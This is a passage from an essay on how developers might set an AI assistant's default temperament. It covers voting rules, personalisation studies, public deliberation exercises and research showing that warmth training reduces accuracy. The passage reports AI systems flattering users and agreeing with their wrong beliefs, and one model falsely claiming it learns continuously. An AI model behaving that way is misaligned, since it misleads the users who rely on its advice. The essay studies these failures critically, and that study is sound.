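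| Default | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.730 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.690 | 0.60 |
| Blunt | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.614 | 0.61 |

The affirming answer has the highest average score but is nearly worthless to the minority. Under the worst-off rule, the blunt answer wins because its lowest score is 0.61, slightly above the balanced answer's 0.60. Choosing the blunt answer over the balanced one lowers the score by 0.09 for each member of the majority and raises it by 0.05 for each member of the minority. Among 100 users, the total loss is 8.1 and the total gain is 0.5.

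Chakraborty and colleagues' method could do a little better by mixing answers. If the assistant were blunt 71% of the time and balanced the other 29%, both groups would get about 0.64. But the average would still be lower than if it always gave the balanced answer, and the assistant's manner would be unpredictable.

The balanced answer looks like the sensible choice here, and a developer could reach it by giving the minority extra weight but not complete priority. Moving from the affirming answer to the balanced one makes the majority worse off by a total of 9 and the minority better off by 5, so the balanced answer is best if each minority user counts for between 1.8 and 16.2 majority users. Above that range, the blunt answer is best. The developer would still have to justify a weight, but in this example a wide range of weights gives the same result. *MPO* (2025) warns that training methods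 of both kinds have practical limitations.

### Giving each group its share

Another approach is to let every group's favourite appear in proportion to the group's size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, both unrestricted RLHF and Nash learning will always give the first. A shift of two percentage points would make them always give the second.

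Their rule requires that

probability of an answer / share of people who like it best ≥ α

where α is a number between 0 and 1, and 1 means exact proportionality. Comparisons between pairs of answers don't reveal the shares exactly, because two populations with different favourites can produce identical results. The method therefore works out which shares are possible and chooses probabilities that fit them closely. It also limits how much a group can gain by voting tactically, and it has an adjustment that moves the result towards an answer that beats all the others in pairwise votes.

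Proportionality does little for the minority in the kiosk example. The assistant would give the affirming answer 90% of the time and the blunt one 10%, but it would do so at random, without knowing who was asking. A member of the minority would get an average value of

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.155

which is barely better than the 0.10 from an assistant that always affirms. The rule also counts only first choices, so it ignores the balanced answer, which nobody likes best and everybody finds acceptable. Proportional representation works well for a parliament, where every member sits at once, but each user sees only one answer at a time.

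*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem during training. Its method compares an answer's score only with scores based on the same group's preferences, so the largest group doesn't set the standard for everyone. Like any method that serves groups differently, it helps a user only if the assistant can tell what that user prefers.

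### Letting users change the temperament

Settings avoid this difficulty because users say what they want. Suppose the default is the affirming answer and 20% of the minority switch to the blunt one. The minority's average value is then

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.21

With a balanced default and no settings, the figure would be 0.60. An affirming default with settings would do as well only if about 91% of the minority switched. If most people keep the default, as seems likely, settings are useful alongside a good default but can't adequately replace one.

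A developer could also offer several defaults and guess which one each user needs. If each user got either the affirming or the blunt answer, and the guess were right for 70% of each group, the minority would average about 0.49, much better than 0.21 but still less than with the balanced answer. The majority would average about 0.74, slightly more than with the balanced answer, so guessing would mainly benefit people who were already well served.

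Guesses based on a person's identity can also lead to wrong advice. Wohn and colleagues gave six AI models everyday dilemmas and compared their advice with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Across 345,000 responses, the models disproportionately told autistic users to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. One participant appreciated the caution as protection against burnout, while another said, "It's not helping you be you".

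Several participants preferred to describe a particular trait or need, and some wanted a menu for entering such details. If a user writes "Keep it short and literal" instead of "I am autistic", the assistant has a specific instruction to follow and is less likely to guess what the person can cope with.

Personalisation can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

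A profile of a different user had little effect, so the increase came from the match between profile and message rather than from the extra text. A long conversation containing personal material raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversation was someone else's. A long discussion of unrelated science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points, and when that discussion came between the profile and the message, the total rise was only 2.42 points.

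These figures suggest that an assistant that remembers a kiosk owner's lifelong dream may be less likely to object to the lease. They don't show how often personalised products mislead people, because the users were fictional and the messages were designed to be difficult. None of the tests used a profile that only asked for a certain tone, so the results are a reason for caution about detailed profiles and memory, but a much weaker reason to avoid a warmth setting.

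### Protecting taste and protecting safety

All these remedies use people's preferences to measure what is good for them. That is reasonable for a user who finds cheerful answers tiresome, since the user is the best judge of that. But someone with a delusion may give a thumbs-up to every answer that supports it. The worst-off rule would then count that person as well served, and a menu of temperaments would let them choose the most agreeable one. One person studied by Moore and colleagues repeatedly pasted a message into new conversations to preserve a chatbot's personality despite its safeguards.

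Averaging scores across users doesn't protect such users either. If each person's score must be between 0 and 1, a group making up 0.07% of users can lower the average by at most 0.0007, even if its members go from the best possible outcome to the worst. A gain of 0.001 for everyone else would outweigh that. On this scale, a suicide counts as no worse than the largest disappointment that can be recorded, so a developer shouldn't use the scale to weigh one against the other.

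For safety, then, a developer needs evidence about harm that doesn't come from users' preferences. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated the assistant's responses. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging what would help a person in crisis rather than what that person would enjoy reading.

A developer also has to decide whether to apply the safer manner to everyone or only to people who seem to be at risk. OpenAI redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models. Detection is difficult when so few people are in danger. Suppose a system recognises 90% of the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 6 of every 100 people it flags would have those signs. The other 94 might include a novelist, a grieving widow and someone who was joking. A cold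 or alarmed response would serve them badly, and it might also drive away the six who needed help.

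## What surveys and deliberative polls have found

A developer can ask members of the public how an assistant should treat everyone, instead of inferring a default from how users react to their own conversations. People who never use the product can then take part, and nobody has to judge advice about their own quarrel or business plan. Companies and researchers have had people vote on short statements, rank sample answers, and discuss proposals over a weekend. Participants widely supported honesty, courtesy and openness about what an assistant is doing, but the results don't show how readily people want an assistant to agree with a user who is wrong.

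### Voting on one another's statements

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology. Their sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but they could not match it by race because the recruitment company did not track that. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilot rounds without this filter attracted more spam. This excluded people with no interest in AI, who may still use it, for example through their bank's chatbot.

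Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training could not affect, which left 275 statements.

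To choose among these, they first used Polis's standard method for grouping people who vote alike, which found two groups. They then gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.76. If 98% and 70% agree, it scores 0.69, although agreement still averages 84% across the two groups. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail. The cut-off fell there only because the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

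Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one that strongly disagrees, but it doesn't correct a bias that both groups share. If 90% of each group agreed that an assistant should take its user's side, the statement would score 0.81 and enter the constitution.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between two answers, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". The finished public constitution has 75 of these instructions. On tone, it also favours the most courteous answer and the one "least likely to judge and condemn users". On honesty, it favours answers that are as truthful as possible, keep to facts rather than opinion, admit flaws, and leave out information the assistant isn't confident about.

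No principle mentions flattery, praise or agreement with the user. The closest to a rule against false encouragement is a preference for the answer that "least leads a person on". Another principle is that the AI should be open and honest but also ready to "go along with the flow of conversation", which an assistant could do by agreeing with the user. The constitution does not include one of the researchers' opening statements, that the AI should be obedient to the user.

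These principles do not clearly settle the coffee kiosk case. The wish for friendliness and the dislike of judgement could favour the affirming answer, while the principles on truth favour the balanced one. Huang and colleagues did not ask people how to weigh the principles against each other, and left such trade-offs to the model.

They then trained two otherwise identical models, one with the public's constitution and one with Anthropic's. The models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test on stereotypes, including age, disability and religion. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful, and slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds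 to winning about 53% of comparisons.

Although the public constitution requires good manners in every scenario, the model trained on it was less polite and deferential on contentious subjects than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model said no and explained the evidence, while the Anthropic model declined to take a view. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference in politeness may come from Anthropic's repeated warnings against sounding condescending or accusatory, which the public constitution lacks.

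A principle can also work against the honesty that people asked for. When the researchers asked each model whether it could learn new things, the one with the public constitution answered "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning. The other correctly said that its knowledge did not change. The public constitution favours answers that indicate learning from mistakes, which may explain the false claim. This is one exchange, and the researchers chose their questions to bring out differences. They had no measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

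Both models were experiments, but Anthropic later added one idea from the exercise, respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Most of the public's wishes about tone would have been hard to adopt directly, because participants never saw examples of "friendly" or "honest" answers. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

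### Ranking sample answers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI avoided that difficulty by showing people examples. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests for which the best response was debatable. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different views of how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants also gave reasons for their rankings, scored a list of criteria and added their own.

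The company then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers using the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time, so agreement was fairly high.

This agreement is weaker evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the reasoning model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec itself. The Model Spec is also vague enough in places that a different model might rank the answers differently.

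Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The last comes closest to sycophancy, since a person who believes a conspiracy theory may want an assistant that goes along with it. But participants were ranking answers to someone else's request, as the annotators who built the Community Alignment dataset often were, and those annotators barely favoured answers that expressed agreement.

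OpenAI doesn't single out warmth or readiness to agree in its summary of the results. But it has published the rankings and reasons, so other researchers could grade the answers for agreeableness, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with three older datasets. They might find few clear cases of undeserved agreement, because OpenAI chose requests without an obvious best answer. Such agreement is easiest to identify when the user has made a plain mistake, as the kiosk owner did with the rent.

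OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this, but the researcher's method wouldn't work for a much larger group, because one person couldn't read everyone's reasons.

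Participants were not asked in either version whether they agreed with the proposed rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its proposals may not match what people meant. A person who ranks a gentle answer first may want gentle answers in general, or may have thought that this user was upset.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. Some only clarified the wording of a rule that people already agreed with, while others would have changed the rule. In its internal review, the company weighed the public's preferences against its safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that could not be seen in the rankings. For example, a participant who approves of one politically persuasive answer isn't asked what would happen if the assistant wrote millions of them.

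The company also says it is less likely to adopt a public proposal to change a rule the higher that rule ranks in the Model Spec's order of authority. By that standard, the public could more easily change the default of warmth than the higher-ranking rule against sycophancy.

OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each difference in isolation. They could favour erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Temperament raises the same problem. One reassuring answer may look kind, but people ranking it are not asked how a year of reassurance will affect the user or the user's partner. OpenAI concludes that future studies need to give people more context and more time to deliberate.

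### A weekend of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s as a practical attempt to get closer to people's reflective preferences, meaning what they would think if they had a good opportunity to consider an issue.

A deliberative poll starts with an ordinary survey of a representative sample. Participants then receive briefing materials, which outside experts have checked for balance, and discuss the arguments in small groups. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts with competing views. At the end, participants take the survey again. A control group takes the survey both times without joining the discussion, so the organisers can check whether opinion would have changed anyway.

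*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll about chatbots that Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran in October 2023. The participants were 336 people in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States, with another 1,108 in the control groups. Each country held its own discussions. Over one weekend, participants considered 38 proposals and the arguments for and against them. They talked by video on a platform that managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened when someone was rude.

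The polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people to find these participants. Some 39% of those invited took part, or about 9% of everyone surveyed. YouGov's panels are made up of people who signed up to answer surveys, so the sample was not strictly random. The researchers weighted the results to match each population's age, gender and education, but weighting can't fully correct for differences between people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who aren't.

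The table gives the percentage of participants who favoured each proposal before and after the event. It doesn't subtract changes in the control group.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be human-like | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
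| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Use emotional cues to offer support, only if the user is informed | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Draw out deep thoughts and feelings to offer support, only if the user is informed | 63.6 → 71.2 | 55.5 → 56.2 | 57.9 → 66.3 | 56.9 → 56.4 |
| Personalise using the user's online activity | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
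| Personalise using online activity, with permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66.0 → 73.3 | 60.9 → 65.5 | 68.4 → 66.0 | 62.8 → 67.1 |

Support depended most on whether users knew what was happening. After discussion, majorities in all four countries accepted a chatbot that was as human-like as possible if the user knew about it, and at least 64% opposed one if the user did not. When the question left out this condition, only Spain had a majority in favor of human-like chatbots, while opposition in Germany rose from 37% to 45%.

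Some of the growth in support came from undecided people forming an opinion. In the United States, support for using emotional cues rose by 6.5 percentage points, but opposition also rose by 1.1 points and the average rating barely moved. The share answering "do not know" fell by almost 5 points. In Spain, opposition to the same proposal fell by 6.6 points and the average rating rose significantly, so the discussion there seems to have persuaded people.

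Discussion widened some disagreements. The gap between Brazilian men and women over human-like design nearly doubled, and the views of Germans under 25 moved further from those of older Germans. A deliberative poll can therefore leave a developer with a clearer disagreement than before, which the developer still has to settle with some voting rule.

Participants were also willing to limit the kinds of chatbots available to other adults. After discussion, between 73% and 78% in each country wanted developers to train chatbots for friendly companionship only, not romance. About 37% thought informed users should be free to use chatbots however they liked, including for romance. A user attached to a chatbot's affectionate manner could lose it in such a vote, even if most voters had never wanted that kind of chatbot themselves.

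The poll's most relevant proposal on bluntness was that an assistant should be able to respond "in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive". Support after discussion ranged from 33% in Germany to 41% in Spain. But the proposal covers both manner and subject, so a person who dislikes crude jokes and a person who dislikes harsh criticism would give the same answer. The results therefore don't show that people oppose telling the kiosk owner that the plan won't work.

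### From chatbots to agents

Later forums dealt increasingly with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford lab held discussions with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033.

Participants considered 19 proposals. *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they favoured human-like agents that could respond to emotional cues. They also supported agents that remembered earlier conversations, especially if users could see and control what the agents remembered. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that people preferred to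 make an active choice about memory rather than have it on by default or be asked only once. They wanted an agent to tell users when it was picking up emotional cues and responding in a human-like way.

These findings seem more favourable to human-like manners than the divided answers of 2023. But the two polls covered different countries, technology and proposals, so they can't show that opinion changed between them. On a related claim, that chatbots would make people feel less lonely, agreement rose in every country during the 2023 poll, though negligibly in Brazil. Agreement with the equivalent statement about AI fell during the 2024 poll.

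The most recent forum with published findings took place in November 2025, when 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal as partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. A survey of more than a thousand people for the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, which informed the forum, found similar caution about letting AI act independently.

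The 2025 participants preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted the agent to learn about their culture from them directly, not infer it from location or language. This partly supports letting people state how they want to be treated, which several of the autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed also preferred. The finding doesn't show what the assistant should do before a user has told it anything, which is what a default is for.

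Stanford planned another forum with more companies for 2026, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's mid-2026 page, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists industry and Meta forums only up to 2025. The lab's other recent work is less closely related to temperament. Its October 2025 poll for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* concerned algorithms that make decisions about people rather than chatbots. At a forum on wearable devices, which Meta lists for November 2025, 550 people answered questions about privacy.

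### What discussion can repair

Some bad judgements about assistants come from not knowing how they work, and discussion can help. After the 2023 event, the share of participants who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (produce false information) rose from 40% to 60% in Germany and from 34% to 50% in the United States, but only from 25% to 33% in Brazil. Chang and colleagues found that on questions with a single correct answer, knowledge rose as fewer people answered "don't know", which suggests that people were learning something new more than correcting a false belief.

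The same process could teach people what affirmation does, but it hasn't yet done so. The 2023 participants who supported chatbots that draw out a user's deepest feelings formed their opinion without the evidence from the experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues, which appeared in 2026.

Discussion also makes people slow down and hear objections. A user can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading that a plan is brilliant, but someone in a deliberative poll has to listen to people who would have wanted a warning. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are informative too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. For example, opposition to chatbots that seem human without the user's knowledge was strong at the start and grew in every country.

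### A pull that people feel only in use

People can reject flattery during a weekend of discussion and still enjoy it afterwards. The participants in these forums were considering general proposals, not being told that they were right in a quarrel of their own. A briefing document also can't reproduce the growing sense of being understood that Ibrahim and colleagues recorded over three weeks of use.

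The evidence on human-like manners hints at such a difference. After chatting with GPT-4o, 76% of participants in the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues said they would prefer a more human-like assistant. In the 2023 forum, between 40% and 54% of each country's participants favoured human-like chatbots after discussion. The questions and countries differed, so the comparison only suggests that a human manner appeals more in use than in debate.

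People often mistake flattery for objectivity, so someone could also leave a deliberative poll firmly in favour of honest assistants and then choose a flattering one. If a developer made its assistant more candid because a poll supported candour, the assistant's ratings might well fall. Lower ratings would not show that the poll was wrong, just as a thumbs-down does not show that the kiosk owner's plan was good.

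Participants who have never relied on an assistant for comfort may make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much it helps. This might have happened in the vote for limiting companionship. In Germany, Spain and the United States, most participants used chatbots for less than an hour a day, and some had never tried one. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the detached view is always wiser.

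### Who frames the question and who acts on the answer

Outside experts vetted the briefing materials for the Stanford forums, which protects against one-sided information. But a company can influence a poll in other ways. Meta picked the four countries for the 2023 forum, OpenAI picked the requests that its participants ranked, and Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project wrote the first statements on Polis. Those statements probably mattered least, because participants added many of their own.

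The wording of a proposal can also favour one side. Both 2023 proposals about emotion gave the purpose as offering "the greatest potential support". Neither mentioned that the same techniques could keep people talking longer or make them more dependent, although participants heard arguments on both sides before answering. Adding "only if the user is informed" makes the answers even harder to interpret, because some people may have been voting mainly for disclosure.

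In all four countries, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points during the 2023 event. Participants may have learned about real benefits, warmed to AI because its makers had asked their opinion, or both. It isn't possible to tell which from the published changes.

A sponsor can also choose which results to emphasise. CDDRL's account of the 2024 forum stresses transparency, consent and security, and says that people were less comfortable with agents that acted without making clear what they were doing. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* also mentions transparency and user controls, but introduces the results as support for "a vision for personalized AI" and connects them to the company's hopes for "personal superintelligence", although participants had discussed memory, tailoring and emotional cues and had not voted on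 superintelligence.

No company in these exercises promised to do what the public recommended. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the 2023 forum as a complement to advice from experts and others. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the commitment to using this kind of input was "very real". After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results, and the Stanford lab arranged calls to tell past participants what had happened to their input. Meta says it will publish periodic updates on the effect of each forum. These steps don't oblige a company to follow the results, but they make it easier to notice when it ignores them.

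Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, writes that in more than three decades of public deliberation, excellent processes have often produced thoughtful recommendations that had no effect, while more modest processes have sometimes changed policy. A well-run poll on temperament could also have no effect, particularly if the company would lose users by following its recommendation.

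One reason for a developer to keep a veto is that people in a forum can overlook risks such as mass political persuasion, which OpenAI reasonably worried about. But a company that decides on each recommendation after seeing it can also accept only the ones that suit its plans. Outsiders would have less reason to suspect this if the company had said beforehand what kinds of recommendation it would refuse.

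### A poll that would test agreeableness

The published results of these polls include no direct test of how agreeable the public wants an assistant to be. A suitable poll could combine elements of each method and let participants use an assistant for a while before voting, so that they know what they are voting on.

The organisers would draw about 1,600 adults at random from the population, including people who don't use assistants. An independent body would write the questions and the briefing. In the opening survey, participants would read short cases in which a user is right, is plainly wrong, or faces a choice that depends on taste. The kiosk plan could be one of the plainly wrong cases. Each case would come with several answers that are equally friendly but agree with the user to different degrees. For each case, participants would say which answer they would want for themselves and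 which should be the default for everyone.

For the next two weeks, half of them would use an affirming assistant for everyday matters, and the other half an equally friendly one that points out mistakes. The organisers would exclude medical questions, large sums of money and people in crisis, because false reassurance could do real damage in those cases. Half of each group would then attend a weekend of discussion. Their briefing would cover the experiments on the harms and benefits of affirmation, and accounts from people who rely on it.

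This gives four groups of 400:

| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Used the affirming assistant | 400 | 400 |
| Used the correcting assistant | 400 | 400 |

Everyone would then repeat the survey. Comparing the columns would show the effect of discussion, and comparing the rows would show the effect of use. With groups of this size, the organisers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% support in one group and 60% in another. They could also test whether discussion has less effect on people who have grown used to affirmation, but its effect would have to differ by about 14 percentage points between the two rows for them to have the same chance of detecting the difference. The study would need fewer people than the 2,653 who took part in the 2023 forum and its control groups, so the scale is realistic, although two weeks of use would add to the cost.

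The survey should also ask people about a trade-off that the earlier exercises left out. An assistant that catches more mistakes will sometimes object when the user is right. Participants could say how many unwarranted objections they would accept for every ten real mistakes caught. The typical answer might, for example, be two before the discussion and four after it. A developer could use that number to set how readily the assistant disagrees, which would be hard to do with a vote for "honesty".

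Two months later, the organisers would let participants choose which assistant to keep, and ask the survey questions again. If most people who had voted for correction chose the affirming assistant, the developer would have measured how far participants' choices differed from what they endorsed. It would still have to decide which should count.

Even this poll would provide almost no evidence about rare dangers. By OpenAI's estimate, about one person in a sample of 1,600 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and the organisers would try to exclude that person.

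## Separating warmth from agreement and setting limits

In surveys and forums, people have asked for assistants that are both friendly and honest. To try to provide both, a developer could let users' preferences determine the manner of an answer, including its warmth, length and formality. The developer would also set a rule in advance that stops the assistant from endorsing anything false or harmful, however popular the endorsement might be.

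This compromise works only if a developer can make an assistant warmer without also making it more agreeable, and the two often increase together. Someone also has to write the rule, and most of the people it affects will have had no say in it.

### The kiosk plan under a split rule

The developer would first check possible answers against the owner's own figures, then let people choose among those that pass.

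| Answer | What the owner learns about the rent | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Nothing | No |
| Cold and affirming ("The plan is sound. Proceed.") | Nothing | No |
| Warm, with a reminder to watch costs | Too little to act on | No |
| Balanced | It would take nearly three-quarters of sales | Yes |
| Blunt | It would take 73% of sales | Yes |
| A page of formal analysis advising against the lease | It would take 73% of sales | Yes |

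In the earlier example of 100 voters, the affirming answer won a majority vote by 55 to 45. If the check removes it, the balanced answer beats the blunt one by 100 to 0. The check would also remove near-copies of the affirming answer, which could otherwise change the winner of a Borda count. Anyone who finds the balanced answer gushing can still pick the blunt one in the settings, because both give the same verdict.

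The rule restricts what the assistant endorses, not what it helps with. If the owner reads the warning and still wants the lease, the assistant can help write to the landlord. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug as asked. The assistant can also encourage an owner who has already signed, as long as it doesn't pretend that the rent is affordable.

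It is harder to decide what the assistant should do when the user hasn't asked for an assessment. Suppose the owner mentions the figures in passing and only wants a name for the kiosk. OpenAI's Model Spec says that deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding is a lie by omission, so the assistant should probably address the rent in a sentence before suggesting names. But an assistant that audited every plan a user mentioned would be exhausting, so the rule needs a threshold for how serious a mistake must be before the assistant raises it unasked.

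Harm is also harder to check than falsehood. Arithmetic can show what share of sales goes to rent, but not whether a user should stop speaking to a sister. Anthropic defines sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would really benefit them. Deciding what would benefit a user requires a view of what is good for them, which brings back the dispute about paternalism. On such questions, a fixed rule can stop the assistant from inventing facts or overstating its certainty, but it can't supply the right advice.

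An answer's style can also defeat the rule. An answer with four sentences of praise and one clause about rent might pass a literal check and still leave the owner ready to sign. A strong preference for short answers could lead the assistant to omit the warning altogether. A better check would be to ask test readers what share of sales the rent would take, and reject any style that left many of them unable to say.

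Mistakes in the check matter more than their rate suggests, because the developer is choosing the answers people like best. Suppose the assistant drafts 16 answers, eight of which wrongly endorse the plan, and the check misses each bad one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one bad answer passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If users like affirmation best, the assistant will send a bad answer whenever one passes. Choosing at random among the answers that passed would give the owner a bad one only about 4% of the time. The proposed penalty for agreement also depends on a reliable detector.

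### What warmth training did to accuracy

The best evidence against the compromise comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Ibrahim and Hafner also led the three-week trial of affirming assistants described earlier. The three researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself.

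*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) tested models on questions with clear answers. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the averages are a better guide to the typical effect. In one of the paper's examples, most models say that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, while a warmer one might call it an interesting response.

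The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors from the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows are the direct evidence of sycophancy. But the warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user expressed no opinion, so most of the damage was a general loss of accuracy rather than agreement with the user. The result for sadness is the most worrying for a default temperament, because developers would most want an assistant to be warm when the user is sad.

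Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Retraining alone doesn't explain the harm either, because when the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

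However, the training covered more than tone. The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) told GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail, but also to offer "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and to validate the user's feelings. Reassurance is close to endorsement, so a model that learns to reassure people from thousands of examples may go on to reassure the kiosk owner about the rent. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the warm examples included plenty of friendly disagreement.

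The five models are also old by late 2026, and they learned only by imitation, with no reward for being right. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial training is more sophisticated, and they don't claim that every way of adding warmth reduces accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, but leave open whether either would work. Their results are good evidence that adding warmth carelessly makes a model less accurate, but much weaker evidence that the loss is unavoidable.

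Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of retraining led to smaller and less consistent losses, though accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated a wrong belief. A warmth setting that works by adding instructions could therefore lower accuracy as well as change the tone. The developer should test accuracy at every setting, not only the default.

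### Graders that reward kindness

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers during training, and a grader meant to reward kindness can end up rewarding agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one set of grading criteria, or rubric, that rewarded the value and another that rewarded its opposite. The request did not mention sycophancy. They then used each rubric to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps.

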